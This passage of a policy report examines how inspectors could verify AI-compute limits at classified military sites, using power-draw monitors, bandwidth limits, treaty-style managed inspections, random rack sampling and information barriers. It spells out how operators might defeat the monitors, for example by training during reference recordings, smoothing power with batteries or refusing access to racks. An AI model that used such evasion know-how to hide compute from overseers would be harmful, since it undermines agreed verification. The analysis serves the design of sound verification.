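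Kimpson's method needs no examples of cheating. The operator declares what the chip will do, which in this experiment was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Inspectors record the current during that work, and software learns the pattern. It then scores each five-second window of new current by how much it differs from the recordings. The software flags a window if its score exceeds a threshold set using separate recordings, and it raises an alarm if it flags three windows out of five.

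The experiment tested prohibited training both undisguised and disguised in five ways: alternating it with permitted work, running it alongside permitted work, varying the timing of its steps, padding it, and lowering the chip's power limit. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, whatever the disguise.

On a separate test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within text generation. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that the recording had captured in full, typically within 3 seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms in that half hour, which is too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour on a busy chip.

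The monitor's weak point is its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them entirely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, a failure inspectors would quickly notice. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to train the software but included it in those used to set the alarm threshold, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 bursts. It also gave no false alarms, so inspectors would have thought it was working perfectly.

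An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose by training while the inspectors made their recordings. Adding about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold stopped the monitor from detecting one of the disguises. Inspectors who tested the monitor by running known training without a disguise would have been falsely reassured, because it still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training.

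### From one chip to a classified site

Kimpson's experiment shows that a chip's current can expose some hidden training, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would work on a military data centre. Kimpson measured one chip, while large training runs use thousands. The disguises did not adapt to the detector, whereas a government could buy the same equipment and practise evading detection. The 99.9% figure also comes from recordings Kimpson used to develop the method. Only the false-alarm rates and the results from the test day come from data set aside for testing.

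False alarms would add up too. If each of 3,200 chips gave one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 360 an hour. They could respond only when many chips raised the alarm together, as chips in a large training run probably would, but nobody has measured how well this would work.

The method is also hard to use at a classified site because it checks whether a chip is doing declared work. The operator must declare every kind of work, and inspectors must be sure that nobody trains a model while they record each one. An intelligence agency would have to let inspectors record its codebreaking and image analysis, then invite them back whenever it had a new program. In Kimpson's test, undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The probe also sat on the chip's own power cable, so someone would have to install thousands of probes inside a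 building that inspectors may not enter.

A meter outside the building would be easier to accept. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for a pattern that such a meter could pick up. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results at the same time, repeating this cycle about once a second. The whole site's power use rises while they compute and falls while they exchange results. Text generation has no such regular pattern, since requests arrive and finish at different times.

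The software can follow the rhythm of training even when that rhythm speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, while wrongly flagging 1% of permitted work. The simulated operator tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step often succeeded. The best version of this disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the software still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a small training test, the disguise also required 93% more compute to produce an equally good model.

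These figures are encouraging, but they don't come from a real data centre. A large battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm in power draw, and an operator might have an innocent reason to install one, since power companies dislike loads that swing every second. Inspectors would then need a meter on the battery or closer to the chips. Some permitted work also draws power in a regular rhythm.

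The military would probably also be allowed to train small models at an excluded site. The rhythm does not show how large a run is, so the detector would react to permitted training as well. Inspectors would have to fall back on total energy, which limits hidden compute poorly.

Better evidence may be coming. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own trials with a rack of H200s, along with work on power analysis. It also reports that the startup Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack verification equipment on racks of H100 servers and publish the failures. Both companies develop this technology, so the attacking team's independence matters. Testing on racks is a big step up from testing on one chip, but it is still far from monitoring a secret data centre whose owner is trying to defeat the verification.

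### Traffic across the fence

An agreement could also limit the bandwidth of connections across the perimeter, meaning the amount of data they can carry each second. This would make it harder to split a forbidden training run between an excluded site and another one. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals, five of which include some restriction on bandwidth or delay, though they list it as a control on hardware, not on a site's outside connections.

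A slow connection between sites can greatly slow training that is split across them. A model with 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If two sites had to exchange that much after every training step, each exchange would take about 27 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, or 44 hours at 10 megabits per second. With steps that take about a second, the chips would spend almost all their time waiting, even on the faster connection.

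Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps between exchanges, and by compressing what they send. A limit of 1 gigabit per second might only inconvenience a state that used these methods. A limit of 10 megabits per second would be a serious obstacle, but a military might reject it if the site had to receive satellite images all day.

One solution is to limit outgoing data much more strictly than incoming data. An intelligence site takes in vast numbers of images and sends out fairly short reports. Two sites that share a training run must both send and receive data, so a low outgoing limit at each excluded site would slow the training without cutting off the images analysts need. The limit would also help the host, because a thief who had broken into the network would need the same 44 hours to copy the model out at 10 megabits per second, giving the guards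 more time to notice.

Inspectors could also record how much data flows and when, leaving the contents encrypted. If two sites sent each other large, similar amounts of data at regular intervals, inspectors would have reason to ask questions. This wouldn't prove that anyone was training a model, because two data centres that back up each other's files might produce a similar pattern.

None of this would detect training within a single site, where the chips exchange results over the building's internal network. It would also do little to restrain a site running AI systems as researchers. 1,000 H100s might run 10,000 copies, which would together write about 500,000 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is 16 megabits per second, about what one household uses to stream a high-quality film. Most of the text would not need to leave the building.

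### What a military could hold back

Armed forces will object that live power and network readings would show a rival the tempo of their operations. This is a reasonable objection, because the detailed readings that are best for finding training also give away the most. The host could offer less detailed readings instead, with different costs for detection:

| What inspectors receive | What they can still check | What they lose |
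|---|---|---|
| Full readings, a month late | Power limit and training rhythm, in the past | Any chance to stop a run that takes less than a month |
| Monthly averages | Total energy | The training rhythm and short periods of high power |
| Only whether power went over the limit | Power limit | The training rhythm and all changes below the limit |

How much a delay matters depends on the breakout time. With 3,200 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes a year, so inspectors who saw the readings a month late would still have most of the year to react. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take less than four days and finish weeks before they saw the readings. A delay also protects only current operations, because a rival could compare old readings with events it already knew about and learn how the military prepares for an attack.

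Averaging meter readings over even short periods erases the training rhythm. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32%, because the high and low phases cancelled out. A military that offered one reading a minute would therefore give up very little privacy and remove nearly all chance of detecting training this way.

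Averaging power use over longer periods also weakens the limit on chips. Suppose a site uses 20 MW for three days and 1 MW for the other 27. Its monthly average is 2.9 MW, enough for about 1,700 H100s on the earlier assumptions. But the site could have 11,900, and in those three days they could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the threshold above which MIRI would ban training runs.

If the purpose is to bound the number of chips, the best compromise is to report only whether the site exceeded its limit. This detects the three-day surge and reveals nothing about operations below the limit. Inspectors could not recognise training, however, unless the host let them put the fast meter and its software behind a sealed device that outputs only yes or no.

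The host can also protect itself by giving idle chips meaningless work to keep its power use constant. Inspectors could then receive live readings without learning when the military was busy. At $80 per megawatt-hour, a full year's electricity for a 5.4 MW site would cost about $3.8 million, which is small compared with roughly $100 million of chips. But meaningless work that hid a military operation could also hide the power pattern of a training run, so inspectors should accept it only at a site with too few chips to break the agreement even if all of them trained constantly.

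## Inspection with limited access and cleared host escorts

Power readings can put an upper bound on how many accelerators are running in a closed hall, but inspectors have to go inside to count them. Armed forces have admitted foreign inspectors to secret sites before, under rules that limited what they could see. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for this kind of managed access, and the START treaties let American and Russian inspectors count nuclear warheads hidden under covers.

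### How managed access works

A member of the Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection. The timetable in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which is Part X of the treaty's verification annex, runs from the inspectors' arrival in the country:

| Time | What must happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
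| Within 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the perimeter that the accusing state drew, or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours | The inspectors reach the perimeter and start watching the exits |
| Within 108 hours | The inspectors go in |

The accusing state's perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and must not cut through existing security fences. If the host proposes a different perimeter, it must enclose the whole area requested. The two sides then have up to 72 hours at the site to agree, after which the host's perimeter applies. The host gains time and distance this way, but it must still provide access within the original perimeter. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

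Inside, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" but may protect national security. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It can let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening every one, and do the same with the contents of a sensitive building. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

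Under Part X, a host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must also assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received, so a refusal is recorded. But Part X doesn't require the host's effort to succeed. If the host has tried everything it considers reasonable and the inspectors still can't tell what is under the cover, they can only report that they couldn't determine it.

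The timetable would be far too slow for chips. Up to 120 hours can pass between the host learning the location and the inspectors going in, and technicians could empty many racks in those five days. The inspectors may check vehicles that leave, but not people or their private cars, so someone could carry out an accelerator in a bag. Part X has a faster procedure for most declared facilities, with inspectors at the perimeter within 24 hours of arrival and a briefing of at most three hours before they go in. Because an excluded site would also be declared, negotiators could start from that procedure and add searches at the door of the hall.

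### The challenge nobody has made

Britain tested managed access at some of its own military sites while diplomats were still negotiating the Convention, and reported that managed access could protect secrets without defeating the inspection. The tests were useful, but the hosts and inspectors worked for the same government, and nobody was hiding a weapon.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba has accused the United States, but neither accuser requested an inspection. No government requested one in Syria either, even after a government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma in April 2018, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden,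 2020) argues for using the procedure there.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, which draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that formal challenges go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator. In an AI agreement, the suspected violator might be a great power itself. US law also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

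Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual compute readings should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. At an excluded site, the trigger could be a power reading over the agreed limit or a delivery missing from the ledger. This would help only where the host had already accepted the meter or the ledger. It would be simpler to give each side a yearly quota of visits that need no reason, as the START treaties did. Inspectors could then count the racks occasionally, while the exclusion would still protect the military's programs and data.

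### Counting warheads under covers

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991. New START, which also limited these weapons, took effect in 2011. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, while START allowed 28.

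New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* describes how inspectors counted the warheads on a missile. Within an hour of the inspectors naming a base, the host had to stop removing missiles and any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold one. The host also could not start adding or removing warheads. The inspectors then chose a missile to inspect.

Host staff could detach the missile's front section and prepare it out of sight, in a room that the inspectors had already searched, while the inspectors watched or sealed the exits. The staff could cover each reentry vehicle, the cone that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. The inspectors could look at the covers beforehand and measure the rigid ones, which made it harder to hide two cones under one cover.

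The escorts then chose a spot within five metres of the front section, and each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look at it from there. If the host had declared four warheads, there should have been four covered cones. Afterwards, the inspectors could check the room for any warheads that the staff had left out. They learned how many warheads the missile carried but very little about their design.

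Sometimes the front section also held an object that the host said was not nuclear. The host could prove this with a neutron detector, since nuclear warheads emit neutrons. The escorts took two background readings at least 50 metres away and averaged them. The object passed if its own average reading was no higher than

threshold = B + 4√B

where B is the background average. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140. Random counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, so an innocent object would very rarely fail by chance. The inspectors chose the point to measure and the escorts positioned the detector.

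START's inspections verified only that a missile carried no more warheads than the maximum assigned to its type, while New START's verified the actual number, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. Checking the maximum was easier, but it could still cause trouble. Sixteen years after START was signed, Russia held a demonstration to help confirm that its SS-25 missiles carried no more than their assigned number of warheads, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007).

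An AI agreement could use either method. Under a START-type rule, every accelerator rack would count as full, and inspectors would only have to check that it held no more than the maximum for its type. A military with half-empty racks would lose part of its allowance but would not have to open every server. Under a New START-type rule, inspectors would count the accelerators installed in each rack.

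New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The United States and Russia had stopped inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia rejected American efforts to restart them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023. NTI's *The End of New START* notes that the United States detected no Russian breakout from the limits, but could not confirm in three consecutive reports that Russia was complying with the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded that limit during parts of 2024.

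On 19 November 2026, China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

After the inspections stopped, American satellites could still photograph Russian silos, but the images could not show how many warheads each missile carried. Satellites are even less useful for counting chips in a data hall. If a state suspended inspections of the hall, the last chip count would quickly go out of date.

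### A visit to a classified data hall

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think physical inspections could start immediately, without new technology. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. A military would probably refuse cameras in a classified hall, but it might accept a count under rules like New START's.

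Suppose a hall has 2,100 racks. The military declares that 100 of them hold 32 H100s each, which uses up an allowance of 3,200, and that the other 2,000 hold only ordinary processors and storage. The inspectors want to count the declared chips and check that the other racks hold no accelerators.

The hall closes to deliveries and removals within an hour of the inspectors naming it. Size criteria like those for START in the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects* would not work for chips, so the closure applies to every bag and toolbox. Staff can leave only after a search.

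The inspectors leave their phones and other electronics outside, as under New START, which did not let inspectors use personal devices at a site. Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives inspectors the personal inviolability of diplomats. If an AI agreement did the same, the host could not simply search an inspector it suspected of carrying a hidden camera, so the inspectors would have to agree in advance to walk through a scanner.

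The host provides a floor plan with a number for every rack. The inspectors walk the aisles to check that the plan is complete, then seal all the rack doors. They will examine all 100 accelerator racks, plus 150 of the others, which they choose by drawing random numbers in front of the escorts. Random choice protects the host as well, because an inspector who also worked for an intelligence agency could not pick the rack that looked most interesting.

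At each chosen rack, cleared host staff switch off the screens and cover the labels and cabling. The cabling could reveal how the machines work together, and so something about their purpose. They then break the seal, open the door, slide out the servers and lift the lids. The inspector counts the accelerator boards, compares their serial numbers or tags with the ledger, seals each board and reseals the door. At 15 minutes a rack, 250 racks would take 62.5 hours, or about 16 hours for four teams working at once.

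Staff would have to shut down servers before opening them, which might interrupt work the military needed that day. The military could move the work elsewhere for a few hours if it had spare capacity. It could also postpone the visit in an emergency, though the right to postpone would need a limit. The covers prevent inspectors from checking whether fast cables join the servers. If the agreement restricted those connections, the host would have to uncover some of them.

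Before the inspectors leave, the host reviews their notes and images. This was easier under New START because the escorts took every photograph, with a camera the host provided. The inspectors agreed on the angle and checked that the print was in focus. Under Part X, inspectors must not keep material that proves irrelevant, and the host may see the draft report and ask that confidential information not be circulated more widely.

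The host should not be able to destroy an image on its own, because the image it most wants to remove may be evidence of a violation. The two sides could put a disputed image in a container with two locks and leave it at the site until they resolve the dispute. The inspectors should always be able to leave with a record of how many racks they opened, how many accelerators they found, and which requests the host refused.

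### What a random sample can find

If a fraction f of the racks breaks the declaration, the chance that one randomly chosen rack is clean is 1 − f. The chance that n racks are all clean is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 2% of the racks violate the declaration, checking 150 racks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. In the example hall, 2% would be 40 racks with undeclared accelerators, holding 1,280 chips at 32 H100s per rack.

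| Ordinary racks that hide accelerators | Hidden H100s | Chance that 150 checks find one | Time to 10^26 FLOP, using hidden and declared chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.5%) | 320 | 53% | 332 days |
| 40 (2%) | 1,280 | 95% | 261 days |
| 100 (5%) | 3,200 | Over 99.9% | 183 days |

The sample is usually enough to detect the violations that matter at this threshold. Ten hidden racks would escape detection almost half the time, but they would shorten the breakout time by only about a month. They would matter much more under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because their 320 chips could reach it on their own in about 37 days. Inspectors would have to open about 600 racks to detect a violation of this size with 95% probability.

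Denser racks also make sampling less effective. If the hidden racks held 72 chips each, as newer Nvidia racks do, ten of them would hold 720 chips, each faster than an H100. Negotiators would need to base the sample size on how much compute could fit in one rack.

The formula treats each draw as independent. Inspectors would not open the same rack twice, which makes their chances slightly better. The other assumptions are more likely to fail, and a cheating host would try to make them fail:

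- Every rack is on the list. A sample says nothing about a room missing from the floor plan.
- The host can't predict or influence the draw.
- The inspectors recognise an accelerator when the lid comes off.
- Nothing moves between the draw and the opening, or from an unchecked rack to a checked one.

If the inspectors handed over all 150 numbers in the morning without sealing the racks, the staff would have hours to empty the ones at the end of the list. Seals on every door prevent this, and new seals on the inspected racks stop anyone from hiding hardware in them later. The serial numbers stop a host that has secretly moved chips to another site from showing the inspectors the same boards twice to hide the shortfall.

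Repeated visits improve the odds of detection if the violation stays where it is. A second visit with 150 fresh draws would raise the chance of finding one of ten hidden racks from 53% to 78%. But the second visit would not help if the host removed the racks beforehand and brought them back afterwards, unless inspectors at the gate noticed.

The host could undermine the sample by refusing access to the racks it wants to hide. With 40 hidden racks, the 150 draws would include about three of them on average. The host could call those three too sensitive to open and let the inspectors see the other 147. Even if the agreement counted each refused rack as full, the host would lose only 96 H100s from its allowance while hiding 1,280.

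A better rule would scale the refusals up to the whole hall. Three refusals in 150 are 2%, and 2% of 2,000 racks is 40. At 32 H100s per full rack, the rule would add 1,280 H100s to the state's count. This would be harsh on a host that had three genuinely sensitive racks, but the host could avoid the penalty by offering other proof, as Part X requires. For instance, it could show that a rack's power cable carried no more than 10 kW, which is enough for seven H100s at 1.4 kW each.

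### The escorts' double role

Host escorts open the racks for inspectors and also protect the secrets inside them. Under guidance from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, escort officers must protect the facility's confidential information and clear up any doubts that arise during the inspection. In a classified data hall, an escort ordered to hide 40 racks would politely cover equipment and apologize, very much as an honest escort with 40 sensitive racks would.

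Under New START, inspectors chose what to check and the host's escorts did the handling in front of them, so anyone faking a result would have had to do it while the inspectors watched. For example, the inspectors picked a missile and the escorts uncovered it. Before using the host's satellite receivers to confirm a silo's location, the two sides tested them at two known points, one chosen by an escort and the other by an inspector. The inspectors could also examine and seal detectors that the host supplied.

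Having cleared escorts open equipment works well for counting, because the inspector can see whether a board is there. It would work badly if the inspector had to rely on an escort's explanation. If an escort typed a command and the screen showed that a server had no accelerators, the inspector would learn only what the host had programmed the screen to show. The agreement should therefore require escorts to open equipment, but not to interpret it for the inspector.

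Negotiators could also use mixed teams, with inspectors from the rival state and an international body alongside the host's cleared staff. The international member would be a witness if the other two disagreed about what happened. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspected each other directly in 95% of cases under bilateral treaties, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time. They argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. But each additional visitor is another person who might learn or leak something.

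A third possibility is to send inspectors from a state that both sides trust, after the host has cleared them to see secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention already bars nationals of the accusing and inspected states from the inspection team. The accuser may still send an observer if the host agrees, and the host controls what the observer sees. Cleared inspectors could look under more of the covers and report only whether the count was right.

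Two allies of the United States could probably find inspectors whom the host would clear and the other side would trust. This would be much harder for the United States and China, because a country close enough to Washington to receive American secrets would have little credibility in Beijing. The host could also use its power to grant clearance to reject the most capable people. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing on a long list of names in advance and drawing the team from it at random.

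For a simple count, the best starting point is to let inspectors choose what to check and have the host's staff handle the equipment. This method has been used on nuclear weapons, and it does not depend on finding a country that everyone trusts. It also needs fewer specialists, because a good technician can count boards. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that an inspectorate paying $80,000 to $130,000 a year would struggle to recruit senior machine learning engineers, who may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

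None of these arrangements would detect a conspiracy that kept inspectors out of the right room, but the escorts might know about it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective and note that they have strong precedents. An AI agreement could give staff at an excluded site a protected way to contact the inspectorate, but a government willing to cheat would choose its escorts for their loyalty and might punish their families.

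### Keeping the chips away from sensitive bases

Even when covers hide what is in a rack, an inspector crossing a base to reach a data hall might see new aircraft, count the guards or notice that a submarine has left. Harack and colleagues' best practices include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that states have allowed inspectors and their equipment physically close to secrets. The two countries also applied inspections to intermediate-range missiles before the more sensitive long-range ones. An AI agreement could start with visits to a few less sensitive military computer halls, so that escorts gain some practice before inspectors open racks at an intelligence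 agency.

A hall outside the main base would make nearly every check easier, because it could have its own fence, power line and gate. The two sides would also have less to argue about when setting a perimeter.

A separate hall is easier to identify and attack than one deep inside a base, and the military would have to pay for guards, secure cables and perhaps a new building. These costs are much lower if the military has not built the hall yet, so a state that expects to sign an agreement has a reason to consider inspections when choosing a site. If older machines are already in a bunker, the military could move the accelerators out or accept an inspection route with screens along the corridors.

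## Information barriers: from warheads to classified AI training

Inspectors who count the accelerators in a classified hall learn how much a military could compute, but not whether it has trained a forbidden model. To check that without reading the military's programs, they would need an information barrier, which shows only a yes-or-no answer. Weapons laboratories have built several of these barriers since the 1990s, all to check nuclear warheads or their parts.

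START and New START counted warheads through the missiles and bombers that carried them. Yan and Glaser (2015) point out in *Nuclear Warhead Verification* that a future treaty might limit the total number of warheads, which would require inspectors to check individual ones.

Suppose a state presents a sealed container and declares that it holds plutonium from a warhead. Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, which a detector can record through the container's wall. The full recording might reveal secrets about the weapon, so the inspectors never see it. A sealed processor checks the recording against a rule both sides agreed on beforehand, then turns on a green light for a pass or a red one for a fail. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* describes a layout in which the detectors and processor are inside the barrier, and the operator can reach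 only the display, the controls and the power supply.

### Checking for a property or for a match

The agreed rule can take two forms. An attribute check tests whether the object has certain general properties, such as more than 500 grams of plutonium. A template check tests whether the object's radiation matches that recorded from another object that both sides already accept as genuine.

Templates can be simple. Sandia National Laboratories' Trusted Radiation Identification System compares just 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in one energy range, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). Pantex, the American plant that takes warheads apart, has used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in their containers.

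An attribute check is easier to agree on than a template check but also easier to fool, because a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass it. A template check requires someone to establish that the reference object was a real warhead, because if it was a fake, every identical fake will pass.

### What the laboratories built

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on attribute checks in the Trilateral Initiative so that the IAEA could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in a classified form. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) describes a prototype that American experts demonstrated at Los Alamos in June 1999. It checked that plutonium was present, that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1 (which indicates weapons-grade material), and that the mass was above a threshold. It showed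 each result with its own pair of red and green lights.

In August 2000, the United States showed a Russian delegation a more ambitious device from a separate project and used it on a real component of an American nuclear weapon. The device took about an hour to check six attributes, including the plutonium's age and whether it was symmetrical. If anyone opened the casing or inserted a classified object incorrectly, a safety circuit cut the power and erased the memory. The American facility certified that the device would not reveal its secrets. The builders wrote the documentation as if Russia would authenticate the device, but White does not describe Russia doing so.

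The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons. Thomas Shea, a nuclear consultant, says that new administrations in the United States and Russia decided to "call it a success, and walk away". The technical work continued, and in June 2009 Russia demonstrated a jointly designed device called AVNG at Sarov. It checked the same three attributes as the 1999 prototype. Smith writes in *AVNG* that the United States paid for the device and a Russian institute built it.

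Britain and Norway began their own information barrier project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the NPT barred Britain from helping it learn to make them, so even a small leak would have been a legal problem as well as a military one. Their barrier checked only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold. Each country built a prototype from the same design, according to Hoibraten (2011).

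Norway and the United Kingdom tested their information barrier on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then changed its analysis to improve accuracy and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. Their *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) says the barrier could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but describes it as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

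### A test that never records the secret

All these devices record secret data and are meant to keep it from leaking. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording it. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

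Their method shines neutrons through an object onto a row of detectors, which contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to some neutrons, so that it already contains a number of bubbles:

preload = N − R

N is the number of bubbles the full beam would make in a detector with nothing in the way, and R is the number it makes after passing through a genuine warhead. If N is 1,000 and R is 300 at one detector, the host preloads that detector with 700 bubbles. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, whatever the warhead contains. A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles brings the detector preloaded with 700 to 1,200.

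The host could still cheat by preparing preloads that match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns the sets of detectors to the objects, one of which is a reference warhead that the inspector trusts. With one reference and one fake, a cheating host has an even chance of being caught in the first round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of this with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a hood. When the inspected pattern matched the reference, each of the seven detectors showed about 1,191 bubbles, within the expected random variation. Three of the four altered patterns tested differed very clearly from the reference. The fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, differed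 by an amount that chance would produce about 1.3% of the time.

This demonstrated the principle well, but cubes are much simpler than a warhead, and the experiment used no nuclear material and only one viewing angle. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, also identifies ways the method could leak information. The final count hides the preload only if the measurement is done correctly. If someone forgot to turn on the neutron source, the detectors would show the preload itself. A slight misalignment would reveal some of the object's edges, and even misalignments too small to notice could reveal an image of the object over many tests.

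### Who can trust the box

The host has to confirm that a barrier leaks nothing, a check that weapons laboratories call certification. The inspector has to confirm that the barrier's results are accurate, which is called authentication. The two are hard to combine because a host will most readily certify a device that it built itself and never lets out of its sight, and an inspector has most reason to doubt that same device. It might contain a few lines of code that turn on the green light whenever an operator holds down a certain switch.

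Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, expects the host to supply the equipment even when both sides design it, because the host's facility has its own safety and security rules. The American experts on AVNG therefore insisted on joint measurements of plutonium samples whose composition both sides knew. Luke concedes that this was not ideal. A rigged device could measure the samples correctly but still give false results for the real object.

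Joint design helps because each side can examine the plans before there is anything secret to protect. The American and Russian experts met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly conference calls. Luke concludes that adversaries can design such a device together, but that the work took much too long and suffered from staff turnover. Britain and Norway wrote their software twice, in a high-level language and in a low-level one closer to machine instructions, to learn which was easier to authenticate.

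The inspector can also choose at random between identical units. If the host delivers ten, the inspector picks one to use and takes the other nine home. The unit that measured the secret object has to stay with the host, because its memory might still hold secrets, but the nine spares have never been near the object. The inspector can therefore dissolve their chip packaging, cut them apart and compare them with the plans. If the host rigged only one of the ten, there is a 90% chance that it is among the nine the inspector examines, and if the host rigged them all, the inspector has nine chances to notice.

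This works only if an examination can reveal the rigging and nobody swaps the chosen unit before the measurement. Simple parts are the easiest to examine. For the final comparison, one American device replaced a general-purpose computer with an 8-bit microcontroller of the kind found in a microwave oven. But it used commercial equipment elsewhere, including a version of Windows XP, and White reports that this made the device easier to build and harder to authenticate.

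### Two questions for a classified cluster

On a military cluster, the secret object would be the record of what the chips did. Inspectors might want to ask two questions about it:

| Question | What goes into the sealed computer | What it does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was total training below the threshold? | The training code, the data, and copies of the weights saved during the run | Reruns random parts, counts the FLOP in each and adds up the total | Yes or no |
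| Has this cluster run only approved models? | The approved models, and the cluster's recorded inputs and outputs | Feeds a random sample of the inputs to the approved models and compares the outputs | Yes or no |

The question about the threshold is an attribute check, since any small enough run would pass. The question about approved models is a template check.

An intelligence agency might train a model with 10 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens of intercepted messages. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the run would need about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP for new models. It would take three and a half days on 1,000 H100s. The MIRI draft requires the agency to give its rivals supervised access to the messages. With an information barrier, the agency could instead show only that the total was below the limit.

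The agency first has to commit to a record of the training run. During the run, devices on the network cables compute a hash of the data that passes through them. A hash is a short string that changes if any part of the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the agency keeps everything else. Harack and colleagues call these strings cryptographic commitments, because the agency can't later substitute different data without the inspectors noticing.

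Afterwards, the agency loads its records into a sealed computer, which checks them against the hashes. The computer must then check that the records describe a real training run. Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original, so it reruns a sample. Suppose the agency saved the weights at 1,000 evenly spaced points. After receiving the hashes, the inspectors choose 60 of the intervals between these points at random. For each, the computer loads the weights from the start of the interval, trains on the recorded data and checks that the result matches the weights recorded at the end.

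If 5% of the intervals are false, 60 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The checks would take 100 H100s about two days. The computer then shows its answer and wipes its memory.

A barrier for warheads can make its final comparison on a microcontroller, but a barrier for AI training needs advanced AI chips for its reruns. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the entire structure of such a chip after it is made. Cutting up spare chips to inspect them would also help less than it does with microcontrollers, because a flaw could be hidden among an advanced chip's billions of parts.

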